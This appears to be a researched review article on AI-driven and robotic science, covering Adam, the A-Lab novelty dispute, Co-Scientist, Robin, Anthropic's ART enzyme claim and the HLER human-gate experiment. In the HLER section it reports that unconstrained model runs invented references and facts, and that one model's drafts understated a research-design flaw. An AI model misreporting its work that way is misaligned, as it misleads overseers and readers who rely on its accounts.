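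To test a hypothesis, Adam compared the strain without the gene to normal yeast, growing each with and without the added nutrient. It needed all four groups because a nutrient might help any yeast, and a missing gene might slow growth for an unrelated reason. If the hypothesis is correct, the nutrient should affect the two strains differently. Adam repeated each test many times and used machine learning to decide whether the differences were statistically significant.

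Adam formed and tested 20 hypotheses about the genes for 13 orphan enzymes. It confirmed 12 for which the team knew of no earlier evidence. Because growth is only indirect evidence of what an enzyme does, researchers purified the proteins encoded by three genes that Adam had linked to one enzyme and tested them by hand. All three catalysed the predicted reaction.

The researchers also searched the literature and found strong existing evidence for six of the hypotheses. The enzymes had appeared to be orphans only because the database Adam used was incomplete. These six cases support the method, because Adam had reached conclusions that other biologists had already supported by different means. They also show that a machine can mistake a known result for a new one when its database has gaps.

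One of Adam's conclusions was probably wrong. Adam linked the gene YIL033C to the enzyme glutaminase, and the results of tests with 11 nutrients were consistent with this. Sparkes and colleagues later noted that the gene encodes part of a protein that regulates metabolism, which could explain the same growth pattern. Adam's model did not include this kind of regulation, so Adam could not consider that explanation. There is some evidence that the gene has both functions.

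People did a good deal of the intellectual work before and after the experiments. According to the University of Cambridge, the biologists Steve Oliver and Pınar Pir helped build the model of metabolism, designed the basic format of the experiments, and worked out why earlier researchers had missed the genes. Others corrected the model by hand where it conflicted with the database. In its list of author contributions, Aberystwyth University's *Supporting Online Material for the paper "The Automation of Science"* credits Adam with "automated experimentation" and four people with the manual experiments.

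Some critics suggested that "laboratory assistant" would be a better name than "robot scientist". Sparkes and colleagues agree that Adam did not work independently, but reply that assistants don't usually form hypotheses or decide how to test them. On King's scale, Adam fits level 3, closed-loop autonomy, because it worked on a question people had set, within a model they had built.

Adam's work is also much better documented than EURISKO's. The team described it in a formal language, as a tree of more than 10,000 linked units that connects each measurement to the hypothesis it was meant to test. Another researcher can therefore trace a conclusion, such as the one about YIL033C, back to the growth curves behind it.

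### Eve and self-driving laboratories

King's next robot, Eve, searched for drugs. In the design that Sparkes and colleagues describe, Eve would first test compounds from a library of 14,400, at more than 10,000 a day. Once it had found enough that worked, it would stop and retest them at several concentrations. A machine-learning program would then look for a relationship between the compounds' chemical structure and their effect, and use it to choose the next compounds to test. *Improving Reproducibility in Synthetic Biology* credits the finished robot with finding new drug candidates against *Plasmodium vivax*, one of the parasites that cause malaria.

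Adam's hypotheses were competing explanations, so a successful experiment showed what a gene does. Eve's program predicted which compounds were likely to work, and it could be useful without explaining why they worked. King traces AI systems that reason about hypotheses back to Adam, and self-driving laboratories back to Eve. These laboratories usually search for the best material, compound or set of conditions.

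### How the A-Lab worked

Computers can predict stable materials much faster than chemists can make them, and the A-Lab was an attempt to speed up synthesis. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, *Nature*, November 2023) describes the lab, which makes inorganic powders.

The A-Lab's 58 targets were mostly oxides and phosphates that calculations had predicted to be stable. They came from the Materials Project, a public database of known and predicted materials, with additional stability data from Google DeepMind. The team picked targets that the Materials Project marked as "theoretical", meaning they were not in the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database, the standard catalogue of known crystals.

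For each target, the software proposed ingredients and heating conditions based on recipes for similar materials in the literature. Robots mixed the powders, heated them and measured how the product scattered X-rays. Another program interpreted the measurement and decided whether the target had formed. If not, the system changed the recipe and tried again.

Interpreting the X-ray patterns was the difficult part. Atoms in a crystal form a repeating arrangement, which scatters X-rays strongly at certain angles and produces a pattern of peaks. In Rietveld refinement, the usual method of analysis, a program calculates the pattern a proposed structure should produce, then adjusts the structure's details until the calculated pattern matches the measured one as closely as possible. If the powder is a mixture, the patterns of its components overlap.

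According to the original abstract, as listed by the journal index QxMD, the A-Lab made 41 new compounds, or 71% of its targets, in 17 days of continuous operation. Human intervention raised the number to 43, or 74%.

### The dispute over the new materials

Chemists who examined the published X-ray patterns soon objected. The dispute became widely known through posts on X by Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, according to *Scientists might be reaffirming the relevance of human oversight* (da Silva, Du and Eyal, 2026). In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024), Leeman, Liu and colleagues, including Palgrave, examined all 43 products and concluded that none had been new when the A-Lab paper appeared. They judged that most were not the materials the A-Lab had reported, and that the few it had identified correctly were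 already known. Three of those few were first reported after DeepMind copied the crystal database but before the A-Lab paper came out.

Some of their objections concern how well the proposed structures fitted the data. Some fits were too poor to be meaningful. In other cases, the automated refinement had changed the symmetry of the target structure without the authors noticing, or a known material or mixture of known materials explained the pattern better.

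The most common problem was disorder. Potassium chloride has the same crystal structure as table salt (sodium chloride), with potassium in place of sodium. In a blend of the two, sodium and potassium atoms are scattered at random over the same set of positions, so chemists call the crystal disordered. If the two kinds of atom instead alternated in a regular pattern, the crystal would be ordered, and chemists could reasonably count it as a different material.

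The prediction programs gave each element its own positions in the crystal, partly because modeling disorder takes a lot of computing power. The Materials Project contained no disordered compounds. A predicted "new" ordered material could therefore be a known disordered one made of the same elements. Leeman and colleagues believe this happened with two thirds of the materials the A-Lab counted as successes.

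X-rays can often distinguish the two, because an ordered arrangement usually produces extra peaks or changes the height of existing ones. But if the elements have similar numbers of electrons, they scatter X-rays almost equally and the patterns may be indistinguishable. The test then passes right and wrong answers at the same rate (a = b in the reliability formula), so a pass gives no evidence that the ordered material has formed.

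Leeman and colleagues also criticise the logic of the test. A program that checks only whether the data fit the target will tend to find that they do, especially if it can adjust many details of the structure. They argue that anyone claiming a new material must also try to explain the data with known ones. If a chemist heats three elements X, Y and Z to make XYZ, the alternatives include leftover ingredients, compounds of only two of the elements, and known compounds of all three in other proportions. Chemists normally also measure which elements the product contains, although for a mixture this gives only an average.

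Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2026) replied in *Author Correction*, acknowledging the concerns about both identification and novelty. According to Briefly's *Author correction*, a summary of the notice, they re-analysed the X-ray patterns by hand and found that the A-Lab had reached the correct conclusion for 36 of 40 reported successes. The other four were inconclusive, and the authors no longer count them. Reviewers checked the new analysis. The summary does not explain why it starts from 40 successes when the original abstract claimed 41.

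The A-Lab team now says that the materials were new to the prediction platform but not necessarily new to science. The corrected paper is titled *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, without the word "novel".

### Which step failed

The materials were wrongly judged to be new, an error acknowledged in the correction. The people who designed the project made this mistake by treating absence from one database as evidence of novelty. Adam's database had a similar gap, but King's team searched the literature and reported that six of the hypotheses already had support.

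The two groups still disagree about how to interpret the X-ray patterns. The critics think the A-Lab misidentified most of its products, while the authors stand by 36 of them. The critique appeared two years before the correction, so it does not address the manual re-analysis. Reliability also depends on whether the claim is that the A-Lab made new materials or that it made its intended targets. The critics count 0 out of 43 for the first claim, and the authors count 36 out of 40, or 90%, for the second. A measurement that could distinguish the ordered and disordered versions would help to settle the second claim, but ordinary X-ray diffraction can't do this for some combinations of elements.

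There is less reason to blame the physical work. Leeman and colleagues were impressed that robots could take over the laborious steps, the software proposed reasonable recipes, and the whole cycle could run without people. But nobody can calculate a separate success rate for the synthesis without first agreeing on what it produced. A wrong interpretation would also have affected later experiments, since the system stopped changing a recipe once it classified the target as formed.

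Human review did not prevent the error either. The researchers wrote up the results and *Nature* published them after peer review, but specialists in this kind of chemistry found the problem only after publication. The A-Lab ran for 17 days. The detailed critique came in March 2024 and the correction in 2026, so it took more than two years to reach a checked result.

### Autonomous laboratories in 2025 and 2026

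The problem with disorder persists. In a November 2025 seminar, *Continued Challenges in High-Throughput Materials Predictions*, Juelsholt (2025) discussed MatterGen, a Microsoft program that generates new materials. As a demonstration, chemists had made TaCr₂O₆, a compound generated by MatterGen. Their product was disordered, with tantalum and chromium sharing positions, and had the formula Ta₁/₃Cr₂/₃O₂. Multiplying that formula by three gives TaCr₂O₆, so measuring the proportions of the elements could not have revealed the difference.

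Language models now do some of the planning that specialised programs did in earlier laboratories. King cites Coscientist, a 2023 system in which language models searched the internet and technical documentation, wrote code and controlled automated equipment to carry out chemistry tasks. In the 2026 oxidant experiment, a separate calculation reproduced the AI agent's ranking, which is good evidence that the agent read the measurements correctly. It is weaker evidence about the chemistry, because the calculation used the same signals and would have repeated any error caused by a fault in the samples or the instrument.

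These laboratories generally still work on questions that people have set. King's College London's *AI could soon run science itself, researchers suggest* (April 2026) presented a fully closed loop as a future possibility.

Da Silva and colleagues worry that researchers who train in automated laboratories may never learn how an instrument behaves when something is wrong, or when to distrust a result, and that experienced researchers may lose these skills. They argue this but don't measure any loss of skill. The A-Lab shows why such skills matter, since its critics needed a detailed knowledge of crystals and diffraction to find the errors in its results.

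### King's case for automating science

King argues that science must become much more productive to deal with climate change, food shortages, antibiotic resistance, cancer and future pandemics, and that AI is the only feasible way to achieve this. He made a similar argument in 2009, comparing the automation of science to the automation that drove much of the progress of the 19th and 20th centuries.

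King gives several reasons to think that science suits machines. A scientific problem usually has a narrow context, so a program can work on it without knowing much about the rest of the world. Machines can consider more hypotheses than people can, keep track of the probability of each and work without getting tired. He also observes that an experiment may be noisy or hard to understand, but nothing in it is trying to deceive the scientist, as an opponent in business or war might.

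The A-Lab shows the limits of that last point. No one was trying to deceive its software, but two different crystals can produce nearly the same X-ray pattern, and a program that considers only one of them will mistake the other for it. Adam made the same kind of mistake with YIL033C.

King's claim that automation is the only feasible way to make science productive enough is also hard to assess, because he does not compare automation with alternatives such as hiring more scientists or cutting administrative delays. In 2010 Sparkes and colleagues wrote that they did not yet consider their robot systems cost-effective compared with human scientists, although they expected costs to fall. The robots did have the advantage of working consistently outside normal hours.

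King himself warns that AI scientists could automate error, concentrate scientific power and connect a machine's reasoning directly to dangerous physical actions. He therefore wants rigorous evaluation and governance, and complete provenance.

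## Co-Scientist, Robin and an enzyme discovery: machine hypotheses tested by people

Adam and the A-Lab used robots to run their experiments. In three biology projects that drew attention in 2026, language models proposed what to investigate and people did the laboratory work. On 19 May, *Nature* published papers on two of them, Google's Co-Scientist and Robin, from the research organisation FutureHouse. In September, the AI company Anthropic announced that its model Claude had discovered a new enzyme system. Within days, a biologist in Copenhagen said that his group had been studying the same system for four years.

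### How Co-Scientist ranks hypotheses

A scientist starts Co-Scientist by giving it a research goal. Several agents built on Google's Gemini model generate hypotheses, debate them and develop them (Google DeepMind, 2026). Scripps AI Enablement's *Co-Scientist (Google)* divides this work into four parts: generation produces the candidates, reflection criticises them, ranking compares them, and evolution rewrites or combines the better ones, which then go through the cycle again.

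The ranking works like a chess tournament. Each hypothesis has an Elo rating, the kind of number that chess federations give to players. In the standard chess version, if one hypothesis has rating x and its opponent has rating y, the expected score of the first is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((y − x)/400))

After the match, the first hypothesis's rating changes by K(S − E), where S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K sets how far one result can move a rating. For example, if x = 1,200, y = 1,400 and K = 32, its expected score E is about 0.24, so it gains about 24 points if it wins and drops about 8 if it loses. The tournament can rank hypotheses without comparing every pair, which matters because 100 hypotheses form 4,950 pairs.

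A high rating means a hypothesis tends to win when language models compare it with others. The tournament makes no new measurements, so it can't replace an experiment. Bisht and colleagues add that critics and rankers only reorder what the underlying model has already generated, so an idea the model never produces can't win.

Scripps AI Enablement lists three biomedical case studies, on new uses for existing drugs, new drug targets and antimicrobial resistance. The drug study, which Google first described in February 2025, was on acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. People specified the disease and the kind of answer they wanted, Co-Scientist proposed drugs that might work, and specialists chose which proposals to test. In experiments on leukaemia cells, some of the chosen drugs reduced the cells' survival at concentrations relevant to treatment.

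This filtering makes a success rate hard to interpret. Suppose 10 of the machine's 100 proposals would work, and specialists pick five, of which three work. The 60% success rate reflects both the machine's proposals and the specialists' choices, while the machine's own rate is 10%. To separate their contributions, researchers would also have to test proposals drawn at random from the list and drugs that specialists had chosen without seeing it.

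Researchers studying antimicrobial resistance at Imperial College London had already found by experiment how certain genetic elements spread between species of bacteria, but had not yet published the result. They gave Co-Scientist background on the problem, and its top hypothesis matched their finding. Such a match is good evidence of reasoning only if neither the training data nor the background material revealed the answer.

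### Robin's cycle from hypothesis to data and back

Co-Scientist produces hypotheses and suggests experiments. Robin also analyses the resulting laboratory data and proposes what to do next. In *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin*, Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues (2026) call Robin the first multi-agent system in biology to combine these steps in one continuous workflow.

The FutureHouse team used Robin to look for a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration (Ghareeb, 2026, *Robin*). This eye disease is one of the main causes of permanent sight loss, and doctors have few ways to treat it. The disease damages the retinal pigment epithelium, a layer of cells that supports the eye's light-sensing cells. One of the layer's jobs is to engulf and digest worn-out parts of the light-sensing cells, a process called phagocytosis. Robin proposed finding a drug that would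 increase phagocytosis.

| Step | Who did it | What they did or found |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the disease | People | Dry age-related macular degeneration |
| Choose a strategy | Robin | Increase phagocytosis in the retinal pigment epithelium |
| Propose drugs | Robin | Candidates including ripasudil, which doctors already use |
| Run the first experiments | People | Tested candidates on cells in the laboratory |
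| Analyse the data | Robin, with a check by people | Identified ripasudil and a second compound, KL001 |
| Propose a follow-up | Robin | Measure which genes become more or less active |
| Run the follow-up | People | Sequenced RNA from the cells |
| Interpret the result | Robin, with a check by people | Greater activity of the gene ABCA1, a possible drug target |

According to Scripps AI Enablement's *Robin (FutureHouse)*, Robin produced all the hypotheses, analyses and figures in the main text of the *Nature* paper. Robin ran its data analysis several times and combined the conclusions. Clinical Laboratory International reports that human analysts then worked through the same raw data and confirmed its findings. Their check is more informative than repeated runs of one model, but, like the recalculation in the oxidant experiment, it could not reveal a fault in the raw data.

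The experiments support the claim that ripasudil increases phagocytosis in cultured cells. The team also reports validating the result in primary human cells, which come directly from human tissue and usually resemble the body's own cells more closely than long-established laboratory lines do. For ripasudil to help patients, increased phagocytosis would have to slow the disease, the drug would have to reach the right cells in the eye at a sufficient dose, and years of treatment would have to be safe. Experiments on cultured cells can't establish any of this. According to Nature Asia, the Robin team notes that treatments would need preclinical tests and clinical trials.

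The evidence about ABCA1 is weaker. The RNA measurements show that the gene became more active in treated cells, but this could have caused the increased phagocytosis or been a separate effect of the drug. One way to find out would be to block ABCA1 and see whether the drug still increases phagocytosis.

Robin fits level 2 on King's scale, workflow autonomy, because people ran the experiments and returned the data. It still contributed more of the reasoning than the A-Lab's software did. Both teams say their systems should work with researchers and that a scientist would always be in the loop.

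### Anthropic's search for unknown enzymes

Anthropic formed a biology research group in the spring of 2026 and built a laboratory for it in the San Francisco Bay Area. *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats*, which the company published on 23 September 2026, says that Claude "autonomously discovered" the system with only high-level direction from Anthropic's scientists.

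CRISPR is a defence system that bacteria use against viruses, and biologists have turned it into a tool for editing genes. Its DNA contains short repeats with other sequences between them. The cell copies this stretch into short pieces of RNA, which guide a cutting protein to matching DNA. Researchers can therefore aim the protein at a new DNA sequence by supplying different RNA. Biologists first noticed CRISPR because of its odd repeats, so a similar pattern elsewhere is worth investigating.

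*Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* (Goel, 2026) describes how the Anthropic team asked Claude to search public databases for interesting, uncharacterised reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. About 950 agents examined more than 200,000 of these enzymes in 21 hours, selected about 3,500 candidate systems and reduced those to 20. They processed about 210 million tokens, the units of text that a language model handles. Anthropic estimates that an expert would need weeks or months for such an analysis.

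One agent noticed a repeating pattern in the DNA beside the gene for a reverse transcriptase. It counted the repeats, measured the gaps between them, searched the literature for earlier descriptions and filed a report for people to review. Anthropic named the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptase. ART occurs mainly in bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, and has three parts: the enzyme, a neighbouring gene with an unknown function, and the array of repeats. Researchers had already found the enzyme. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*, the company claims only that Claude appeared to be the first to recognise key features of the wider system, including the array and the additional protein.

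People carried out all the laboratory experiments. According to Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus*, the team began with data other researchers published in 2022 on the RNA present while the bacteriophage SA1 infects bacteria. The data contained many small RNAs copied from the repeats. The scientists then put the repeat region into *E. coli* and found small RNAs there too. These results show that cells copy the array into RNA, one of the features it shares with CRISPR. They don't show that the reverse transcriptase is active, that it uses these RNAs, or what the system does for the virus.

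Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, nevertheless wrote on X that the company suspected a new gene-editing mechanism. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that he called the finding "preliminary" in remarks to the UN Security Council. Aaron Engelhart, a geneticist at the University of Minnesota, told CNN that the results were very interesting but did not demonstrate gene editing. Anthropic published the results as a preprint, without peer review.

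### The account from Copenhagen

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said the finding matched his own group's unpublished work and that the group had been sharing its research with Claude. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) carried the New York Times report on his claim. The Insider's Russian account of the same report, *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, reports that he first found the enzymes in 2022 and that his group identified the associated RNA molecules more than a year before Anthropic's announcement, using the same 2022 data that Anthropic later used. It also reports that he had worked with Claude for three years, had uploaded drafts of his dissertation and of a manuscript about the enzymes, and was worried that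 Anthropic had trained later models on this material.

Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier published work describing ART. It also said that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its molecular biology team had no access to them.

Mestre later gave CNN a more cautious account, which appears in Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. He still called the two findings "essentially the same", but said he was not accusing Anthropic of deliberately taking his work and couldn't demonstrate that it had. He said information about his work might have reached the model through training, but he now thought it more plausible that the search relied on more scientific knowledge and human direction than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests. Anthropic did not respond to CNN's request for comment. On 9 October, NDTV's *Did AI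 Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* reported that there was no established evidence that Anthropic had used his unpublished work.

Some evidence supports the second explanation. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, pointed out that four of the preprint's six authors are senior molecular biologists. Its lead author had worked in the laboratory of Jennifer Doudna, who shared the Nobel Prize for CRISPR. People with this background chose reverse transcriptases as the subject, which removed most of the possible search before any agent started. As with Lenat's morning reviews of EURISKO, the result alone doesn't show how much the people contributed.

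The groups may also have reached the same result independently, since both used public DNA sequences and the same published experiment. Amodei said a team at Stanford had independently described a comparable but distinct system, which suggests this was a promising area to search.

To help test whether the public data were enough, researchers could give another company's model Anthropic's original instructions and the same databases. That model would need to have no web access, to have finished training before the announcement and never to have received Mestre's drafts. If it also picked out ART, Mestre's unpublished work would not be necessary to explain the discovery. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the model might be less capable than Anthropic's.

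The dispute also bears on whether ART is novel. Claude's agent searched the literature, but that search would not find an unpublished dissertation. The A-Lab team had relied on too few sources, but here even a complete search of published work could have missed the Copenhagen group. Even if ART is new to the literature, other scientists may already have known of it. Finkelstein expects that many scientists will now hesitate to enter unpublished results into these tools. Mestre has already announced that he is moving to other companies' models.

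### What Bisht and colleagues say agents lack

Bisht and colleagues argued in May 2026 that current agents are not built for autonomous discovery in the natural sciences. They accept agents as co-scientists, meaning that people keep at least one of four jobs: specifying the problem, operating the instruments, carrying out the experiments or interpreting the results. Co-Scientist, Robin and Anthropic's search all fit that description. Bisht and colleagues think the agents' limits come from how developers train and use the models, so larger models and more tools would not be enough. Besides the three points below, they argue that training on human preferences makes the models' hypotheses too similar.

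The paper's first point is that people still choose the problem, and that the available tools distort their choice. AI systems need something to measure and plenty of data, so researchers who use them drift towards questions that have both. In the search for solid battery electrolytes, for example, a program can optimise how well a material conducts ions. But people must decide whether batteries are currently limited by conductivity, manufacturing cost or the contact between the electrolyte and the electrodes. The paper cites a study of 41.3 million research papers by Hao and colleagues, in which scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as others, while the range of topics studied shrank by 4.63%. That comparison alone can't show that AI caused the difference in output, since productive scientists may be more likely to adopt AI.

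People set the overall subject in all three projects, but the machines made real choices within it. Robin selected phagocytosis as the process to target, and Claude's agents had to decide what counted as interesting. Gustavo Sudre, a professor of genomic neuroimaging and AI at King's College London, calls this a real shift from asking a model to analyse a given dataset. The projects offer mixed support for the claim about distortion. Anthropic's group searched a huge body of machine-readable data, the kind of subject Bisht and colleagues would expect. FutureHouse, by contrast, applied Robin to a common disease with few treatments, where the need is obvious.

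Second, experienced chemists know which recipes fail without some adjustment and which measurements look too clean, but they rarely write this down. Journals also publish few failed experiments. A model trained on papers therefore gets the conclusions without most of the dead ends, and may not learn when to give up a hypothesis. Bisht and colleagues cite Raccuglia and colleagues, who in 2016 trained a program on unpublished failed attempts to make crystals. Its suggestions for making new vanadium selenites worked better than those of experienced chemists.

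The developers of Co-Scientist and Robin partly agree, and both teams call in their *Nature* papers for better access to negative and unpublished results. Mestre's work shows that positive results can be missing from the literature too, sometimes for years. Robin still found a drug that worked in cells, perhaps because the people who ran the experiments had practical knowledge of their own. The crystal study supports the argument by showing that failed experiments contain information that papers omit, but it also limits the argument, because a machine can learn from those experiments once somebody has collected the records. Skills that nobody can fully put into words are harder to record. Bisht and colleagues suggest filming laboratory work and having experts annotate it, which they admit would be expensive and difficult to standardise.

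Third, physical feedback is slow and hard to interpret, and agents make poor use of evidence when they get it. Bisht and colleagues cite Ríos-García and colleagues, who examined more than 25,000 agent runs in eight scientific domains. The agents ignored evidence in 68% of the runs and revised a belief because of contrary evidence in only 26%. An agent that treats a surprising measurement as noise would miss discoveries such as quasicrystals. In 1982 Dan Shechtman saw a diffraction pattern that the accepted theory of crystals ruled out. Many colleagues rejected his finding for years, and he didn't win the Nobel Prize for it until 2011.

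The enzyme search fits the point about speed. The agents finished in 21 hours, but when the dispute began, people still had to find out what ART does. Sudre says most of the work is in turning an interesting pattern into useful knowledge. Robin partly contradicts a stronger claim in the paper, that current agents have no way to feed physical results back into the computational models behind their predictions. It used laboratory data to choose its next experiment but did not retrain the language models that had produced the hypotheses, so whatever it learned about the retina would not automatically carry over to another project.

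### The reply from better models and robots

King is more optimistic. He thinks machines can already automate the individual components of science, and that these now need to be integrated, for instance by connecting language models to formal reasoning, simulations and laboratory robots. He also thinks progress towards AI systems that could make Nobel-quality discoveries by 2050 is ahead of schedule. But he grants that people are still better at tacit experimental understanding and at recognising which questions are important.

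Some of the evidence Bisht and colleagues cite supports this reply. Ríos-García and colleagues found that the underlying model's measured reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in agents' success, and the surrounding software for only 1.5%. Bisht and colleagues use these figures to argue that better software around a model won't fix the problem, but the figures also suggest that a better model might help a good deal. Robin ran on OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7, according to Nature Asia. Both date from the first half of 2025, so Robin's results are a poor guide to what later models can do. Bisht and colleagues would answer that a stronger model trained on the same data would still lack information about the failed experiments.

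More recently, Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports that two of the company's models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8, designed proteins for 15 targets with minimal human involvement after the first prompt. More than 20% of the designs succeeded overall, but the rate for individual targets ranged from 0% to 90%. People still chose the targets, most of which were common benchmarks in the field. Success on well-studied targets with standard tests is weak evidence that the models could solve problems for which no one has yet built a test. Anthropic expects that expert designers would get better results by guiding Claude along the way.

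Robots would remove the need for people to carry samples and data between steps, as Adam and the A-Lab did for narrow ranges of experiments. Anthropic says it is investing in hardware that would let agents operate physical devices safely. Yuval Elani, who works on biochemical technologies at Imperial College London, doubts that robots will take over this work soon. Biology involves many fiddly, one-off tasks that a good student does almost by instinct, and from what he has seen, robots are not close to managing them. Robots also can't make cells grow faster or shorten the years needed to test a drug for a slowly progressing disease.

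In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Zitnik (2026) accepts that biomedical feedback will be sparse, delayed and noisy, and asks how agents could learn from it over days to months. Zitnik proposes that AI continuously review hypotheses as results accumulate and record the hypothesis behind each result, while scientists choose which experiments to pursue.

Bisht and colleagues propose a public register in which every AI system would have to enter its hypotheses before testing them. Failed hypotheses would stay on record, where later models could learn from them. An agent could register its hypotheses automatically, with almost no effort. The register would not have revealed Mestre's earlier work unless he had also entered it, and a scientist who fears losing priority has a reason to delay registering.

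## An experiment with and without human decision points

Lenat did not report how EURISKO would have done without his morning reviews, and nobody ran Robin or the enzyme search without people, so any estimate of how much the people mattered is a judgement. Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, tried to measure this for economics research. They ran the same language model with and without points where a person had to approve the work. Without these points, 72% of runs ended in a critical failure, compared with 16% with them. But the two versions also used different code, and a smaller follow-up experiment suggests that the code mattered at least as much as the people.

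### How HLER divides the work

HLER, short for Human-in-the-Loop Economic Research, produces economics papers from existing datasets. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, proposes research questions, criticises the research design, interprets the results and drafts the manuscript. Ordinary statistical code, rather than the model, prepares the data and calculates the estimates. This code is deterministic, which means that the same input always gives the same output. A coordinating program passes the work between stages and records each one.

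A person acts as principal investigator and controls three gates. At the question gate, the investigator chooses a research question from the model's candidates. At the identification gate, the investigator reviews the identification strategy, the argument for treating a pattern in the data as cause and effect. For example, insured people may see doctors more often because insurance makes visits cheaper, or because people in poor health are more likely to buy insurance. A good strategy uses a comparison that separates these explanations. At the publication gate, the investigator decides whether the finished paper is credible enough to release.

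The investigator has to pass the first two gates before seeing the final estimates, and so can't pick a question or a method because it gives a striking answer. Researchers can make the same commitment voluntarily by registering their analysis in advance, but HLER enforces it.

In one run, the model proposed to test whether a health insurance scheme in rural China had affected inflammation by comparing rural and urban residents before and after the scheme began. This comparison works only if inflammation in the two groups would have followed parallel trends without the scheme, but the statistical code showed that the groups had already diverged before it started. The model's early drafts understated the problem and suggested ways around it, and only later rounds of automated review treated it as a reason not to publish. The human investigator then refused to approve the paper.

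### The main comparison

The main experiment had 200 runs, half with HLER and half with an unconstrained version. Both versions used the same model and, for the reasoning tasks they shared, the same prompts. In the unconstrained version, the model also wrote the code for preparing and analysing the data, and the system moved from each stage to the next without waiting for a person.

Three economists or quantitative social scientists then judged every run by majority vote. They considered whether the data could answer the question, whether the identification strategy was credible, and whether the text matched the estimates and cited real sources. Zhu and colleagues did not tell the judges which version they were judging, but any run that ended with an investigator's refusal would have revealed it.

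The team ran each version 25 times on each of four datasets. They also searched PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, for each dataset's name, as a rough guide to how much text about that dataset the model was likely trained on.

| Dataset | What it covers | Failures with HLER | Failures when unconstrained | PubMed results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Biobank | Health and lifestyle of about 500,000 people | 12% | 64% | 18,601 |
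| China Health and Nutrition Survey | About 30,000 people, in repeated surveys since 1989 | 16% | 72% | 15,772 |
| China Health and Retirement Longitudinal Study | About 20,000 adults aged 45 and over | 20% | 64% | 5,175 |
| China Multi-Generational Panel Dataset, Liaoning | Population registers from about 1749 to 1909 | 16% | 88% | 2 |
| All four | | 16% | 72% | |

HLER failed far less often on every dataset, and the differences are too large to be plausibly due to chance. The biggest improvement, 72 percentage points, came on the historical registers, which the model had probably seen least about. Zhu and colleagues had predicted this, but they call the evidence, which comes from one dataset, suggestive. Among the other three, the retirement study had the fewest PubMed results and the smallest improvement, the opposite of the predicted pattern. With 25 runs in each group, a single run changes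 a rate by four percentage points.

The reviewers also recorded the main problem in each failed run. This was invented references or facts in 21 unconstrained runs and 3 HLER runs, text that did not match the results in 18 and 3, questions that the data could not answer in 17 and 4, and weak identification in 15 and 5. Errors in processing data or running code were the main problem in only one run of each version. Zhu and colleagues take this as confirmation that deterministic code is reliable, but the code that the model wrote did equally well by this measure. Less serious coding errors may have gone uncounted, because the reviewers recorded only one problem per failed run.

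### When a stopped run counts as a success

The reviewers found the identification strategy not credible in 35 of HLER's 100 runs, yet only 16 runs count as failures of any kind. The numbers differ because a run fails only if the output that the investigator approves, or that the system carries forward, contains a critical defect. If the investigator notices the defect and refuses to approve the paper, Zhu and colleagues count the run as a successful containment, as with the study of rural health insurance.

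The paper does not report how many runs the investigators stopped, but the percentages imply a minimum. Even if all 16 failed runs had weak identification, 19 other runs had it and did not count as failures. If the reviewers treated every weak identification strategy as a critical defect, the investigators must have stopped at least those 19.

The unconstrained version could not stop a run, so all of its defects counted. The difference between its 72% failure rate and HLER's 16% therefore partly reflects different scoring rules. The reviewers judged identification by the same standard in both versions, and 69% of unconstrained runs fell short, compared with 35% of HLER runs. HLER thus roughly halved identification failures, while the overall failure rate fell by more than three quarters.

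Whether to count stopped runs depends on what the success rate is for. Readers of the finished papers can ignore stopped runs, which are never published. If the investigators stopped at least 19 of HLER's 100 runs, at most 81 produced finished papers, and 16 of those were defective. At most about 80% of the finished papers were therefore sound, compared with 28% for the unconstrained version. A laboratory that wants answers to its questions has to count the stopped runs, because they took time and produced nothing publishable. By that standard, at most 65 of HLER's 100 runs succeeded, compared with 28 of the unconstrained ones.

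### Separating the gates from the code

HLER differed from the unconstrained version in two ways, the human gates and the deterministic code, so the main experiment can't show how much either contributed. Zhu and colleagues therefore ran an ablation, an experiment that removes parts of a system to see what each one does. It had 80 runs on two of the Chinese surveys, 20 for each combination of gates and code.

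| | With human gates | Without human gates |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic code | 20% failed (4 of 20) | 35% failed (7 of 20) |
| Code written by the model | 45% failed (9 of 20) | 70% failed (14 of 20) |

Removing the gates from the full system added three failures in 20 runs. By Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, a gap at least this large would occur about 48% of the time if the gates had no effect. Pooling the rows gives a better comparison, in which 13 of 40 runs failed with gates and 21 of 40 failed without them. A gap at least that large would occur by chance about 11% of the time. When the rows are pooled the same way for the code, 11 of 40 runs failed with deterministic code and 23 of 40 failed without it, a gap that would occur by chance about 1% of the time.

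The ablation is therefore fairly good evidence that deterministic code reduces failures and weaker evidence that the gates do. According to the paper's subtitle, human oversight makes this kind of research reliable, but in these runs the deterministic code, which involved no person, had the larger effect. The gates may still help, since the failure rate was lower with them in both rows, but 80 runs are too few to measure their effect well. Zhu and colleagues also suggest that gates and code reinforce each other, because removing both added 50 percentage points to the failure rate, while removing only the gates added 15 and removing only the code added 25. The extra 10 points amount to two runs out of 20, and they describe this result as exploratory.

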